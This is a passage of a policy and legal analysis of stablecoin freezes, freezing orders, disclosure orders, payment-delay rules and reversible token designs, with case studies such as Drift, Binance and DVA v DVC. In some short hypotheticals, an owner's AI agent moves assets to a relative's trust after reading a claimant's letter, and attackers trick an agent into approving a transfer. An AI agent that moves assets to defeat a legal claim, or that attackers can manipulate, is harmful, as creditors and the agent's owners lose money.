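Nine days before the Drift theft, Circle had frozen USDC in 16 wallets of businesses including exchanges, casinos and payment processors. According to AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets*, the businesses received no warning, and one of the addresses was a program that moves tokens between blockchains. ZachXBT spoke to an affected company and reported that the freeze came from a civil case in New York whose papers were sealed. He argued that a basic look at the transactions would have shown ordinary business activity, and called the freeze possibly the most incompetent he had seen in five years.

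Circle unfroze the first of the 16 USDC wallets two days after the freeze, according to The Block's *Circle unfreezes one of 16 blacklisted USDC wallets following backlash*. The wallet was tied to the gaming site Goated.com and held about $131,000. By 28 March, five of the 16 were working again, according to Basu (2026) in *‘Crypto’s Sherlock’ Says Circle Is Undoing USDC Wallet Freeze*.

This episode and Drift both fit a rule that Circle acts only when the law compels it, although critics saw a contradiction between them. Under that rule, Circle will carry out a bad order and will do nothing about an obvious theft until an order arrives. The rule protects customers from Circle's own judgement, but not from a mistake by the claimant or the court.

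The episode also shows that a freeze can affect outsiders. An issuer can block only a whole address, so if a business pools its customers' tokens at one address, the issuer cannot freeze one customer's tokens without freezing everyone else's. The business can tell its customers' holdings apart, so a claimant pursuing one of them would do better to notify the business than the issuer.

### The argument over voluntary freezes

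The best argument for voluntary freezes is that an issuer can lift a wrong freeze the next morning but can do nothing once a thief has swapped the tokens for bitcoin. If the suspicion is strong and the freeze is short, a reasonable person might accept some wrong freezes to prevent a few enormous losses. Elem and Talmon found that fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80 per cent of the losses that an emergency stop might have reduced.

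*StableAML* (2026), a paper on detecting laundering, cites research that puts the total frozen at more than $4 billion in USDT and $1 billion in USDC, and concludes that freezes make crime considerably more expensive. Tether now puts its own total above $7 billion, including the tokens from the Binance theft. It says that about $1.2 billion taken through fraud and theft has gone to the owners or to law enforcement.

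The main objection to issuer freezes concerns due process. An English freezing order comes with an allowance for living expenses and lawyers, an undertaking in damages and a return date. An issuer freeze does not automatically include any of these safeguards, and it blocks every token of that kind at the address. Even if the freeze is later reversed, it can leave a business unable to pay its customers in the meantime.

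Outsiders can seldom check issuers' reasons for freezing an address. Wu and colleagues tried to match the 2,113 frozen addresses they studied with public records. They linked 41 to the US Treasury's sanctions list and another 139 to court proceedings. A further 461 had sent the kind of worthless transfers that scammers use as bait. They found no public explanation for the remaining 1,472, or about 70 per cent. Many of these freezes may be based on sealed warrants or confidential police requests, but a holder who wants to object may not know which applies.

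Circle said it acted only under legal compulsion, but the same study's filtering figures imply that it later lifted the freeze on 102 of the 341 USDC addresses it had blocked on Ethereum, or 30 per cent. Some of those freezes were tests and others probably ended when a customer fixed a compliance problem, so this is not an error rate. It does suggest that wrong or outdated freezes are common enough to need a proper appeals process.

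Others object to issuers having the power to block tokens at all. CryptoSlate quotes a pseudonymous investment manager, Santisa, who praised Circle for not blocking the Drift money, whatever its reasons, because active blocking moves the industry away from decentralisation. On this view, a token that its issuer can block at will is not much different from a bank deposit. That is true, and this similarity is the token's main advantage for a claimant with a freezing order.

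Circle's position became less clear after the Binance theft, when it froze USDC within about an hour without having announced any change of policy. F-NEWS's *Nach dem Binance-Hack* reports that Circle said on 5 November that it had coordinated the freeze with law enforcement. According to Ekonomist's *6 milyar dolarlık kripto soygununda yeni perde*, US officials say that a restraining order, issued at the government's request, covered the tokens. Prosecutors reportedly call Circle's block voluntary in court papers. All three accounts could be right if Circle acted first, after a call from investigators, and the order followed. Acting on such a call would fit Allaire's phrase about the direction of law enforcement, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's written claim that it waits for legal compulsion.

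### What American law requires

The GENIUS Act, the American stablecoin law that President Trump signed in July 2025, does not settle the dispute. According to Wu and colleagues, it requires licensed issuers to be technically able to freeze or destroy tokens and to obey lawful orders to block them. But the duty to obey orders does not help victims who have not yet obtained one, and no victim has one in the first hour after a theft.

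Circle wants Congress to fill the gap with a safe harbour that would protect companies from lawsuits when they freeze assets in good faith. Bankless' *Circle CEO Defends Response to Drift Hack, Requests Liability Carveout* describes Allaire making this request in Seoul. Circle wants the protection because an issuer may face a claim from the wallet's owner if it freezes the wrong wallet without an order, or now a claim like McCollum's if it doesn't freeze.

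The GENIUS Act required the Treasury to study new ways of countering illicit finance, which led to the US Treasury's *GENIUS Act Illicit Finance Innovation Congressional Report* (2026). According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Treasury Outlines Innovation Roadmap for Countering Illicit Finance in Digital Assets* (2026), the Treasury is exploring a "hold law" that would let companies temporarily hold suspicious transactions during an investigation.

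The CLARITY Act, a Senate bill, would have let an issuer or exchange delay a transaction, conversion or withdrawal for up to 30 days if it reasonably believed the transaction was connected with wrongdoing, according to Croke Fairchild's *CLARITY* (2026). A written request from a government agency could extend the hold to 180 days. *One Pager Law Enforcement Provisions*, from Senator Lummis's office, says the company would face no civil liability for the hold. Another section would have required issuers to replace frozen tokens with new ones if a lawful order called for it.

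The bill has stalled in the Senate, where it won only 49 of the 60 votes it needed to advance on 15 September 2026 (CoinGape, *CLARITY Act Freeze Tools Could Have Limited $6.3B Binance Losses*). Banks and exchanges have since looked to the financial regulators instead (PYMNTS, *Crypto’s DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC*, 2026).

Cynthia Lummis, a senator who supports the bill, revived the argument the day after the Binance theft. She said the bill would have given companies legal cover to freeze transactions "the instant law enforcement calls". Amanda Fischer of the campaign group Better Markets replied that freezing assets requires a court order. The theft is weak evidence for Lummis because, even without such a law, the issuers blocked nearly all the stablecoins they could. The Drift case supports her argument better, although a safe harbour would have allowed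 Circle to act without requiring it to.

Thirty days is also a long time for a measure meant to gain a few hours. It is more than twice the 14-day limit on a federal restraining order issued without notice, and a judge issues that order only after seeing sworn evidence. The bill would have let a company hold someone's money based on its own belief, and would have taken away the owner's right to sue. A hold of two or three days, ending unless a court intervened, would give most of the benefit if courts could act in that time. Vorotyntseva's lawyers got their order in less than a day, but Wilden took seven weeks to get one.

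A safe harbour or an issuer more willing to freeze tokens would not help an ordinary creditor much. Issuers block tokens because they suspect a crime, and failing to pay for a shipment is not a crime. If the company that owes the money keeps its cash in USDC, the creditor still has to persuade a judge that there is a real risk of dissipation. The issuer can then apply the order within minutes, provided the company has not already moved the tokens.

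## What an order still achieves after the assets have moved

A freezing order binds the respondent personally, so it can still be useful when it comes too late to stop a transfer. The respondent must still obey the order and disclose assets, and both the respondent and anyone who knowingly helps breach it still face punishment. The order also covers the respondent's other assets and anything they acquire later, up to the stated value. How useful these effects are after a fast transfer depends mainly on who the respondent is.

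### An order twenty months later

The Singapore International Commercial Court's *DVA and another v DVC* (2026) concerned assets that had left a cryptocurrency platform long before anyone went to court. The claimants run the platform, one of the world's largest, and the court kept all the names secret. In July 2024 the platform credited a customer with 2,500 bitcoin and 2,500 bitcoin cash, a related token, because it believed he held those amounts in two discontinued wallets. The wallets had been empty since March 2020, but the platform says that, for technical reasons, its ledger had not recorded the withdrawals. The customer converted 20 of the new bitcoin into about 817,000 USDC, then moved the USDC and another 780 bitcoin to self-hosted wallets. He moved the last 200 bitcoin on 7 January 2025.

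The platform says it noticed the mistake later that month. Without needing a court order, it took back the 1,700 bitcoin and the bitcoin cash still in his accounts. It could not reach the rest, worth about S$75 million by the time of the hearing. After months of negotiation it sued in November 2025, and it obtained a proprietary injunction on 26 March 2026, 20 months after the first withdrawals.

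The customer says the assets are his. He argued that the platform's delay showed it had no real fear of losing them, and that damages would be enough if it won. The judges saw nothing wrong with the platform trying to settle first. They also noted that he had declined to give up-to-date evidence of his finances. He had moved 150 of the bitcoin in February 2026, partly, he said, as security for money to pay his lawyers, which suggested that he had little else to draw on. The platform had already applied for the injunction by then and was waiting for a hearing.

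The order gave him 14 days to state under oath where the assets were, how to access them, what he had exchanged them for and which custodians held them. The platform needed these answers because it had trouble locating 380 of the bitcoin and the USDC. It had to get the judges' permission before using the answers in foreign courts. If the tokens are on a foreign exchange, that extra step will give him more time to move them.

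He has strong reasons to obey, though. He founded a blockchain and an exchange, and he is suing the platform for the assets it took back, which include more than twice as many bitcoin as the platform wants from him. He was still taking part in the case in June 2026, when the Singapore International Commercial Court (2026) rejected his request to treat it as an offshore case.

### A company, an individual and a thief

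Other respondents have less to lose. This table gives a rough assessment of what a late order can do against three of them.

| Effect | Company with a business to protect | Individual who can leave | Anonymous thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to obey | Strong | Depends on what they leave behind | Almost none |
| Other and later assets | Strong, includes new income | Good for a home or known accounts | Only accounts that investigators can link to the thief |
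| Disclosure | Strong, since there are accounts and staff | Fair, since refusal can lose them the case | Only from exchanges and banks |
| Pressure on outsiders | Strong | Strong at reputable banks | Strong only if the tokens reach a cooperative exchange |
| Punishment | Fines, seizure, prison for directors | Prison, if they come back | None until someone identifies them |

Even a very late order can be useful, because companies need banks. Khaleej Times' *Dubai court freezes $456 million linked to alleged cryptocurrency reserve theft* (2025) reports a worldwide freezing order made in October 2025 against Aria Commodities, a Dubai company. The money had allegedly left the reserves of a stablecoin, TrueUSD, in 2021 and 2022, and gone into commodity trading and mining projects. Anyone who helps to move it now risks contempt proceedings in Dubai, and a commodities trader can't do much business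 if its banks are afraid to make payments.

If a company's AI agent moves its cash from London to another country overnight, the company still owns the cash, so a worldwide order forbids it to dispose of the money even if the London account is empty. But the order puts pressure on the owners only while the business is worth more to them than the assets. They can abandon a company that has served its purpose.

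The High Court's judgment in *DBLP Sea Cow Limited v Lars Steffensen* (2026) describes an injunction granted after most of the assets had been sold. In May 2025, DBLP transferred 2.5 million shares in the AI company Rezolve to Steffensen, a businessman, to hold on trust until he paid for them. He did not pay, and he sold most of the shares in May and June. When DBLP applied for an injunction in September, his solicitors wrote that it was "too late", but the judge granted one on 2 October that covered the proceeds as well as the shares.

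Steffensen swore that he had spent the proceeds, including about £3.1 million on the debts of a company he owned. If so, the injunction had nothing left to freeze. But he refused to name the people he had paid or to give his bank details. Another judge said Steffensen would face prison if DBLP asked for it, and barred him from defending the claim unless he complied. He didn't, and DBLP won without a trial on 12 February 2026, less than five months after suing. Littleton Chambers puts the judgment at about $7 million. DBLP still has to collect the money, possibly abroad, since there were suggestions that Steffensen had assets in other countries.

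A claimant cannot count on freezing an individual's assets beyond those in dispute. In the Singapore High Court case *DUP v DUQ* (2026), a company said that its former strategy chief was keeping about $1.25 million worth of its tokens. In February 2026 the court granted a worldwide freezing order and a proprietary injunction over the tokens, without notice to her. It later cancelled the freezing order but kept the injunction, on condition that the company strengthened its promise to pay damages. If she had already spent the tokens, the injunction would have been much less useful to the company than the freezing order.

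### Freezing accounts that may not hold the stolen coins

A claimant who can't identify the thief can still freeze any accounts that investigators link to the theft. *Smithers v Persons Unknown* (2026) concerned Inferno Drainer, malware that its developers sold to other criminals. Enyo Law explain that the buyers built websites imitating trusted cryptocurrency platforms, and that the malware emptied the wallets people connected to those sites. The claimants' experts linked a number of accounts to the fraud, and the High Court froze them without notice in mid-February 2026. The court continued the order at the return date in March, when most of the account holders were still unknown.

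According to Mondaq, the claimants alleged that the holders of these accounts had taken part in the fraud, not that the accounts held the claimants' own coins. Their claim was for unlawful means conspiracy, which allows damages against people who combine to harm someone by unlawful acts. Each conspirator is liable for the whole loss and has to pay it out of whatever they own, so the claim did not depend on how fast the coins had moved or where they had ended up.

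Suppose a gang steals £1 million in bitcoin and sends it through a mixer, while one member has £300,000 from another source on an exchange. A freezing order supporting a claim for damages can cover the £300,000, but a proprietary injunction cannot, because the money never belonged to the victim.

This makes the order more powerful and riskier. If the experts have wrongly linked an account to the fraud, an innocent person loses access to their money. The £300,000 might also have come from another victim of the same gang. The freezing order gives the claimant no priority over that victim, but if the claimant gets judgment and collects first, they may be paid with that victim's money.

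The judge asked what use the order would be when nobody knew who the respondents were and the exchanges were abroad. The claimants planned to get judgment without a trial and enforce it in the countries where the exchanges are based. In the meantime, their solicitors were considering asking courts there to enforce the freeze if the exchanges would not apply it voluntarily. The plan works only if the exchanges or their local courts act before the account holders withdraw everything.

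### Asking an exchange who its customer is

An exchange may know the name that the thief is hiding. English courts can order an outsider to reveal confidential information about a claimant's property, a power they first used against a bank in *Bankers Trust v Shapira* (1980). In Wilden's case, the High Court applied five conditions:

- There are good grounds for thinking that the assets belonged to the claimant.
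- There is a real prospect that the information will help to find or preserve them.
- The order is no wider than necessary.
- The claimant's need outweighs the harm to the exchange, including any breach of its customer's privacy.
- The claimant promises to pay the exchange's expenses, to compensate it for any loss, and to use the information only for tracing.

The first condition is hard to meet for claimants like those in *Smithers*, because they do not say that the account holds their coins. They can instead ask for a Norwich Pharmacal order, which requires a third party who has become mixed up in wrongdoing to help identify the wrongdoer.

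These orders can still be effective after the money has gone. In a case brought by the company CMOC, a bank had paid out $6.91 million and €1.27 million in 20 transfers. According to JD Supra, CMOC obtained disclosure orders against 50 receiving banks in 19 jurisdictions and used the answers to name 30 defendants. Once a thief has been identified, the threat of prison begins to matter, and the claimant can look for a house or a salary to freeze.

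The orders depend on recipients obeying them, and HTX did not obey in Wilden's case. They also need a recipient, and no company keeps a record of who owns a self-hosted wallet, so a claimant may have to wait until the thief sends the tokens to an exchange. Waiting can be worthwhile, since thieves often leave stolen tokens unspent for months.

A court can sometimes do more if the thief has put the tokens into a program that somebody controls. RPC reports that in *Tai Mo Shan v Oazo* the High Court ordered the operator of a cryptocurrency platform to use an "ethical hack" to take back stolen assets deposited there and send them to a wallet controlled by the claimant's solicitors. Nobody could carry out such an order against an ordinary Bitcoin wallet without its keys.

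### Undoing a transfer

In England, section 423 of the Insolvency Act 1986 lets a court undo a debtor's gift, or a sale for much less than the asset is worth, if the debtor made it to keep the asset from a creditor. The debtor does not have to be insolvent, and the creditor does not have to have sued yet. The speed of a transfer does not make it harder for the court to reverse, and may help to prove the debtor's motive.

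The power helps when a debtor gives savings to a relative, but it does less about the transfers thieves typically make. Someone who swaps stablecoins for ether at a fair price has not given anything away. Someone who moves bitcoin to their own self-hosted wallet still owns it, so the court has no transfer to reverse and can only order the owner to hand it over. The Act also protects later buyers who paid in good faith, which makes it hard to recover tokens that the first recipient has sold.

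An AI agent could make the owner's motive for a transfer harder to prove. Suppose an owner tells an agent to protect their wealth, and the agent reads a letter from a claimant's lawyers and moves everything to a relative's trust. The court would have to decide whether the owner meant to defeat the claim. It would presumably look at the owner's instructions and whether the owner let the transfer stand after learning of it.

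Recipients abroad are a further problem. *Jurisdictional Gateways and Freezing Orders* (Tonnard, 2026) describes *Gilbert v Broadoak*, in which creditors had a judgment for about £4.2 million against a finance company, then found that it had paid significant sums to or for a woman living in Spain and a connected Spanish company. A judge froze the recipients' assets without notice, but the High Court cancelled the order because none of the rules the creditors relied on allowed them to serve it in Spain. One of those rules applies only while the claim against the main defendant is undecided, so the creditors could no longer use it once they had won. Tonnard thinks a claim under section 423 might do better. The Court of Appeal was due to hear part of the dispute in late July 2026.

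### How often victims get paid

Gary Jones recovered everything he had lost, more than two years after his last payment. According to the High Court's *Gary Jones v Persons Unknown & Ors (No.2)* (2025), he sent about 89.6 bitcoin to a fake trading platform between January 2019 and January 2020. He obtained a freezing order in June 2022, after experts traced his bitcoin to a wallet at the exchange Huobi. Huobi ignored an order to disclose who was behind the wallet, but sent him 89.6 bitcoin when the court gave judgment that September.

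The trace was wrong, as none of Jones's bitcoin had gone into the wallet it identified. Huobi paid Jones from another wallet and then, on the evidence, took the money back from the account of Kyrrex, an innocent company that used the wrongly identified wallet. Kyrrex asked the court to set the judgment aside. In June 2025 the judge refused, partly because Huobi had not needed to use Kyrrex's bitcoin and partly because Kyrrex had waited too long. By then, the Huobi company that had held the account no longer existed. The investigators had not been rushed, since Jones hired them and his lawyers in May 2020 and the expert report came almost two years later.

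Most victims who win in court gain less from it. Cadbury's *Served on the blockchain* describes a case in which two women lost about £10.5 million in cryptocurrency to a fake trader. The first claimant is also called Smithers, but the fraud appears to be a different one. In 2026 the High Court ordered the recipients, many of them still unidentified, to return the traced bitcoin and pay compensation for the other tokens. The women still have to get the bitcoin from people whose names they may not know, so the order is not yet the recovery that Cadbury's headline describes.

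There appear to be no published figures on how often late orders lead to payment. RPC's *Cryptocurrency* says only that the risks around recovering stolen cryptocurrency remain high. Reported cases are a poor substitute because a judgment records what the court ordered, and the public seldom learns whether anyone paid. Reported cases also leave out debtors who settle privately once their accounts are frozen, so they may understate what orders achieve against companies and named individuals.

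## Delays built into payments and withdrawals

Recovering assets after a transfer is slow and often fails, so some regulators and programmers have tried to slow the transfers themselves. A delay helps only if someone notices the problem and gets the transfer stopped before the waiting period ends.

### The arithmetic of a delay

A delay adds its own length to the escape time of every asset that has to pass through it. An order would have caught the slowest assets anyway, and the fastest may still get away. The delay changes the outcome only for assets that meet this condition:

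*response time − delay < escape time ≤ response time*

In the earlier invented example, a thief took £1 million from a company and sent it four ways, with escape times of 10 minutes, 6 hours, 60 hours and 240 hours. This table shows how much of the £1 million the company would have saved if its bank had delayed every payment out of the account.

| Delay | Freezing order after 84 hours | Freezing order after 55 hours | Company cancels after 13 hours |
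|---|---|---|---|
| None | £150,000 | £350,000 | Nothing |
| 1 hour | £150,000 | £350,000 | Nothing |
| 24 hours | £150,000 | £350,000 | £1 million |
| 72 hours | £350,000 | £1 million | £1 million |

With a 24-hour delay, £200,000 would leave at hour 84, just as the slower order took effect, and the table counts it as lost.

The company takes 12 hours to notice the theft, so the one-hour delay doesn't save any of the money. Under the 24-hour delay, the money is still in the company's own account when it notices, so it can keep all of it by cancelling the transfer, without having to trace the money or persuade a judge to freeze it.

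A creditor can't take this shortcut, because the account belongs to the debtor, who wants the payment to go through. The creditor still needs a freezing order, and first has to find out that a transfer is pending. A 72-hour delay would cover the day that the court needed in *Vorotyntseva*, but not the weeks that most claimants spend preparing.

Even a short delay could give a watchful victim time to stop a theft. Binance's security team noticed the October theft 15 minutes after the first transfer. If the team had noticed the withdrawal requests just as quickly, a one-hour delay would have left it 45 minutes to cancel the first request and longer to cancel the rest. This assumes that thieves who could authorise withdrawals could not also switch off the delay.

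Victims of confidence tricks usually notice much later. According to UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average before they realise. Stephen Wilden made 49 payments over eight weeks. If he had spread them evenly, a 72-hour delay would have let him cancel only the last two or three.

### Britain's power to hold suspicious payments

British payment firms normally have to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. The *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) came into force on 30 October 2024 and let firms hold some payments for longer. The power is now in regulation 86 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017), and as of August 2026 it works as follows:

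- By the end of the business day after it receives the instruction, the firm must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer.
- It may then hold the payment while it contacts the payer or another relevant person and decides whether to go ahead.
- By the same deadline, it must tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the payer needs to do, unless telling them would be unlawful.
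- The hold may last only as long as these enquiries require, and no later than the end of the fourth business day.

People usually call this a 72-hour delay. The 72 hours start at the normal next-day deadline, according to the Treasury's explanatory memorandum (reproduced by Better Regulation). Weekends do not count, so a firm that receives an instruction on a Thursday can hold the payment until the following Wednesday.

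In *FG24/6* (2024), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates these firms, explains how to use the power. Firms do not have to use it, according to an earlier FCA consultation, but they have a financial reason to. If they let a scam payment through, they may have to help refund the victim, up to £85,000 per claim, under a separate rule that also took effect in October 2024. However, they are liable for any charges and interest that result from delaying an honest payment.

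The power to hold a payment is almost useless against a debtor, because it covers only fraud by "a person other than the payer", and a debtor who sends their savings abroad is the payer. Once the bank has notice of a freezing order, it must stop the payment anyway, but the regulation does not let it hold the payment just because an order might be coming.

The best evidence on British scam controls, Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), does not isolate the effect of this power. It examined the refund rule and the publication of firms' fraud figures. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the victim is tricked into sending a payment. In the first year of the refund rule, the value of these scams over Faster Payments, the main instant payment system, was £73 million a year lower than in 2023, a fall of about 21 per cent. The extra costs for firms were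 £44 million to £56 million a year.

The consultants' presentation lists the delay legislation as outside the scope of the evaluation. Both rules began in the same month, so the power to delay payments may have contributed to the fall, but these figures cannot show how much. UK Finance adds that the method misses many romance and investment scams, which victims report late.

The rules may soon change. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on scam policies for December 2026. The government's *Payments Forward Plan* includes a Treasury review of the regulations that contain the delay power.

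### India's one-hour delay, proposed and dropped

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, considered a much broader delay. Its *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (April 2026) suggested a one-hour wait on transfers of ₹10,000 (a little over $100) or more. It would have applied to individuals, sole traders and partnerships, but not to payments to merchants, regular bills or cheques. The payer could have cancelled for any reason during the hour.

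The ₹10,000 threshold was meant to exempt small payments while still covering most of the losses. Transfers above it make up about 45 per cent of reported fraud cases but 98.5 per cent of the value. The RBI's main argument for the one-hour delay was that fraudsters keep their victims under constant pressure, and a pause gives victims a chance to think or call someone.

Payers could have exempted an urgent payment or a trusted recipient from the wait. The RBI acknowledged that fraudsters who persuade victims to send money might also persuade them to use this exemption.

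The RBI's draft rules of 23 November leave out the planned one-hour delay, at least for now, according to Panda (2026) in *RBI looks to arm customers with a 'stop switch' for digital payments*. They would instead let customers block all outgoing payments at once, and choose a trusted person to approve transfers above an amount the customer sets. The bank would reject a transfer if the trusted person did not respond within an hour. The RBI is taking comments until 14 December, and banks would have until 1 July 2027 to provide the new tools, according to Mint's *RBI proposes greater customer control for fraud prevention* (2026).

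Under the April plan, a payment would go ahead after an hour unless someone objected, so a victim who still believed the fraudster would lose the money. In the November draft, the payment fails unless the trusted person agrees, so the protection does not depend on the victim noticing the fraud. But customers have to opt in, and a debtor who wants to move assets has no reason to do so.

### Who has to wait

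The RBI reports that banks in Singapore must impose a cooling-off period of at least 12 hours after certain risky actions, such as setting up digital banking on a new device or paying someone for the first time. During this period the bank may limit or suspend outgoing payments. Swedish banks agreed in 2024 to add cooling-off periods, but each bank decides how they work.

Australia's banks promised more payment delays in their Scam-Safe Accord of 2023, a voluntary industry commitment. Some also let customers lock their own digital access. In Brazil, central bank rules introduced in 2021 for Pix, the national instant payment system, let the recipient's bank block a suspicious transfer to an individual for up to 72 hours.

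| What triggers the delay | Example | Who waits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any transfer above a set amount | India's dropped plan, 1 hour | Most people sending larger sums | Frauds that victims notice later |
| A new device or recipient | Singapore, at least 12 hours | People paying someone new | Payments to existing recipients |
| Suspicion at the sending bank | Britain, to the fourth business day | Payers whose payments look suspicious | Scams the bank does not spot |
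| Suspicion at the receiving bank | Brazil, up to 72 hours | Recipients of suspicious payments | Scams the bank does not spot |

Only the first design would reliably slow an ordinary debtor, whose payments may look perfectly normal. It also delays the most honest people.

English courts can already delay one person's disposal of assets by granting a notification injunction, which requires the respondent to warn the claimant first. The claimant then has time to return to court. The injunction is less intrusive than a freezing order, but the Court of Appeal held in *Holyoake v Candy* (2017) that the claimant must still prove a real risk of dissipation. Unlike a delay built into the payment system, it also relies on the respondent to give the warning.

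### A false-alarm calculation

Scams are rare, so even a good alarm mostly stops honest payments. Frontier Economics found that after the refund rule began, scams took £116 of every £1 million sent over Faster Payments. The calculation below applies that rate to £1 billion of payments, of which £116,000 would go to scammers. The other assumptions are invented:

- The bank's alarm flags 70 per cent of the scam money and 1 per cent of the honest money.
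- Victims cancel half of the delayed scam money if they have 72 hours, and a tenth if they have one hour.
- Waiting costs honest users the equivalent of 5 per cent a year on the amount delayed.

| | Flagged payments, 72 hours | All payments, 72 hours | All payments, 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam money delayed | £81,200 | £116,000 | £116,000 |
| Honest money delayed | £10 million | £999.9 million | £999.9 million |
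| Scam money saved | £40,600 | £58,000 | £11,600 |
| Cost of waiting | £4,100 | £411,000 | £5,700 |

With the alarm, the bank delays about £123 in legitimate payments for every £1 in scam payments. On these assumptions, the delay is still worthwhile because each wait does little harm. It would stop being worthwhile if the alarm flagged about 10 per cent of legitimate payments by value instead of 1 per cent.

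Delaying every payment for 72 hours costs about seven times what it saves. Delaying every payment for an hour saves slightly more than it costs, assuming victims cancel a tenth of scam payments by value in that time. If they cancelled only a twentieth, the net benefit would almost disappear.

The 5 per cent is the weakest assumption, because a delay can do much more harm than the loss of a few days' interest. A family whose deposit arrives late may lose the house they were buying, and a shop cannot keep a customer at the till for an hour. The consumer group Which? supported the British power but warned against impeding legitimate payments. Frontier Economics found that stronger fraud controls had caused more friction, mainly for higher-risk payments and customers, but found no clear evidence that people were using Faster Payments less.

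Nobody can do the same calculation for debtors, because nobody knows what share of transfers is dissipation. If that share is smaller than the share lost to scams, a general delay would be even harder to justify for freezing orders than for scams.

AI agents would change both the drawbacks and the benefits of delaying transfers. A company whose agent moves spare cash every night to earn more interest would lose much of that extra interest if each transfer took a day longer. But a delay might have given a person time to notice and cancel the transfer that attackers tricked the Bankr agent into approving.

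### Delayed withdrawals from smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold tokens and release them under set rules. Its designer can require users to request a withdrawal and then wait for a set period before the contract pays. During that period, the holder of a particular key can cancel the withdrawal. The request is public, so the tokens' owner can set up an automatic alert for any withdrawal they did not request.

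*ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (Wang, Wang and Boneh, 2022) describes a proposal for Bitcoin vaults that would let the owner reverse a withdrawal for 24 hours after posting it. It also describes Reversecoin, a blockchain launched in 2015 that imposed a waiting period before each transfer became final. The owner could use a second key, kept offline, to cancel a transfer or confirm it immediately. A thief could therefore get around the delay by stealing the second key or tricking the owner into using it.

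A 2018 design let the sender recall a payment within 30 days. This protected victims of theft, but it also let customers receive a service and then take back their payment. The power to cancel needs some limit to prevent this kind of cheating.

Optimistic rollups, networks that process transactions separately and record the results on Ethereum, typically make users wait about a week to withdraw so that others can challenge a false record of who owns what. A debtor's genuine withdrawal would pass this check, so the delay would give a claimant extra time but no way to stop the withdrawal.

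Who can cancel a transfer therefore matters as much as how long the delay lasts. As with emergency stops, a court order is most useful when a company or a known committee holds the key needed to cancel. If the withdrawal request is public, the claimant would also know when to act.

### Tokens with a dispute period

Wang and colleagues proposed a different approach, in which tokens arrive at once but a panel of judges can take them back for a short time afterwards, such as four days. Their designs adapt ERC-20 and ERC-721, the standards for ordinary tokens and NFTs on Ethereum. A dispute would go through these steps:

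1. The victim posts a request to freeze the tokens, with evidence and a deposit.
2. A randomly chosen panel, of perhaps 12 judges, decides within a day or two whether to freeze them.
3. Both sides present evidence in a trial that could last weeks or months.
4. The panel returns the tokens to the victim or lifts the freeze.

Here a pool of paid judges decides, rather than a court. The system would keep the judges' identities secret until they had voted, to make bribery harder.

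The freeze has to happen within the dispute period. If the period is four days and the panel takes two, the victim has about two days to notice the theft and file a request. Binance could have met that deadline. Osbourne would have missed it because she took 31 days to discover her loss.

A thief could see the request on the public blockchain and move the tokens before the panel decided. The proposed program deals with this by following them. At each address it freezes as much as it can:

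*amount frozen = the smaller of the amount owed at that address and the recently received balance there*

The program then passes any shortfall to the addresses that received payments from the thief's address, starting with the most recent payment. If a thief steals 100 tokens, keeps 50 and sends 25 to each of two other addresses, the program freezes 50, 25 and 25. It does this in a single transaction, so nobody can move tokens while it is running. The researchers prove that it freezes exactly the amount stolen, as long as nobody has destroyed any of the tokens and no earlier freeze affects them.

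This would remove much of the advantage of moving quickly. A thief could still try to swap the tokens for something irreversible, but a careful trader would wait four days before paying, in case a panel took the tokens back. Swaps between two reversible tokens would not require this wait, because a trader who lost one side could ask to reverse the other. The researchers therefore expect that once a few important tokens become reversible, others will follow.

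Honest recipients would have to wait four days to be sure of keeping a payment. Someone who bought a stolen NFT in good faith would lose it, and part of an exchange's pooled customer funds might be frozen. The researchers note that there is no correct way to decide who received stolen tokens when an address has mixed them with its own and then paid two people. Their program puts the burden on whoever was paid last.

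The proposal would not help a creditor. Only the holder of an address directly affected by a transfer could request a freeze, and a debtor's transfer to someone else does not involve the creditor's address.

The researchers built a prototype. A follow-up paper, *R-Pool and Settlement Markets for Recoverable ERC-20R Tokens* (2023), examines how holders could exchange such tokens without waiting. A pool would give them ordinary tokens immediately for a fee. This would make the design more practical, but the pool would have to avoid paying thieves, who would gain the most from exchanging their tokens quickly.

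The main stablecoins have not adopted the design. A four-day wait for buyers would have made it much harder for the Binance thieves to swap their stablecoins. Issuers can already freeze tokens without a dispute period, so they may see little reason to make every payment uncertain.

### Moving to systems without delays

Criminals can respond to a delay by using a system that doesn't have one. In the British evaluation, Frontier Economics found that annual losses from international payment scams, which the refund rule does not cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If British fraud controls had caused the whole increase, it would cancel out more than half of the £73 million fall in domestic scams. The consultants do not attribute the whole increase to the controls, but people in the industry told them that fraudsters may be switching to payments with weaker controls.

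The objection is weaker when the money is already in a system that delays transfers, because the transfer out also has to wait. A thief who breaks into a bank account cannot avoid that bank's delay by choosing a foreign recipient. But a debtor who expects a claim next year has time to wait out a 72-hour delay and move their savings into bitcoin in a self-hosted wallet.

An AI agent that reacted at once to a letter from the claimant's lawyers would also start the 72-hour delay earlier, while the lawyers were still waiting for a reply. If they applied to the court ten days later, the delay would already have ended and would have made no difference.

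### The warning to the debtor

A hold can also reveal that someone is suspicious. The British rule requires the bank to tell the payer about the delay and the reasons for it, which makes sense when the payer is the victim. If a similar rule covered suspected dissipation, the bank would have to tell the debtor what a without-notice application is meant to keep secret. The debtor might then rush to move assets held elsewhere, as the KelpDAO thieves did after a partial freeze.

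A delay that applies to everyone avoids this problem. If all large transfers wait 24 hours, a debtor learns nothing from the wait, and the claimant can use the time to serve an order on the bank. The same is true of a delay on first payments to a new recipient, if the bank applies it automatically. Delays that apply only to selected transfers burden honest users least, but they are also the most likely to warn a debtor.

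Lawmakers could instead allow banks to keep a targeted hold secret for a day or two. The British rule already excuses a bank from notifying the payer when doing so would be unlawful. But a payer who does not know why a payment is stuck cannot explain that it is for wages or a house. A secret hold would need to be short, with a judge available before it ended.

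## Holds applied by AI agents and their operators

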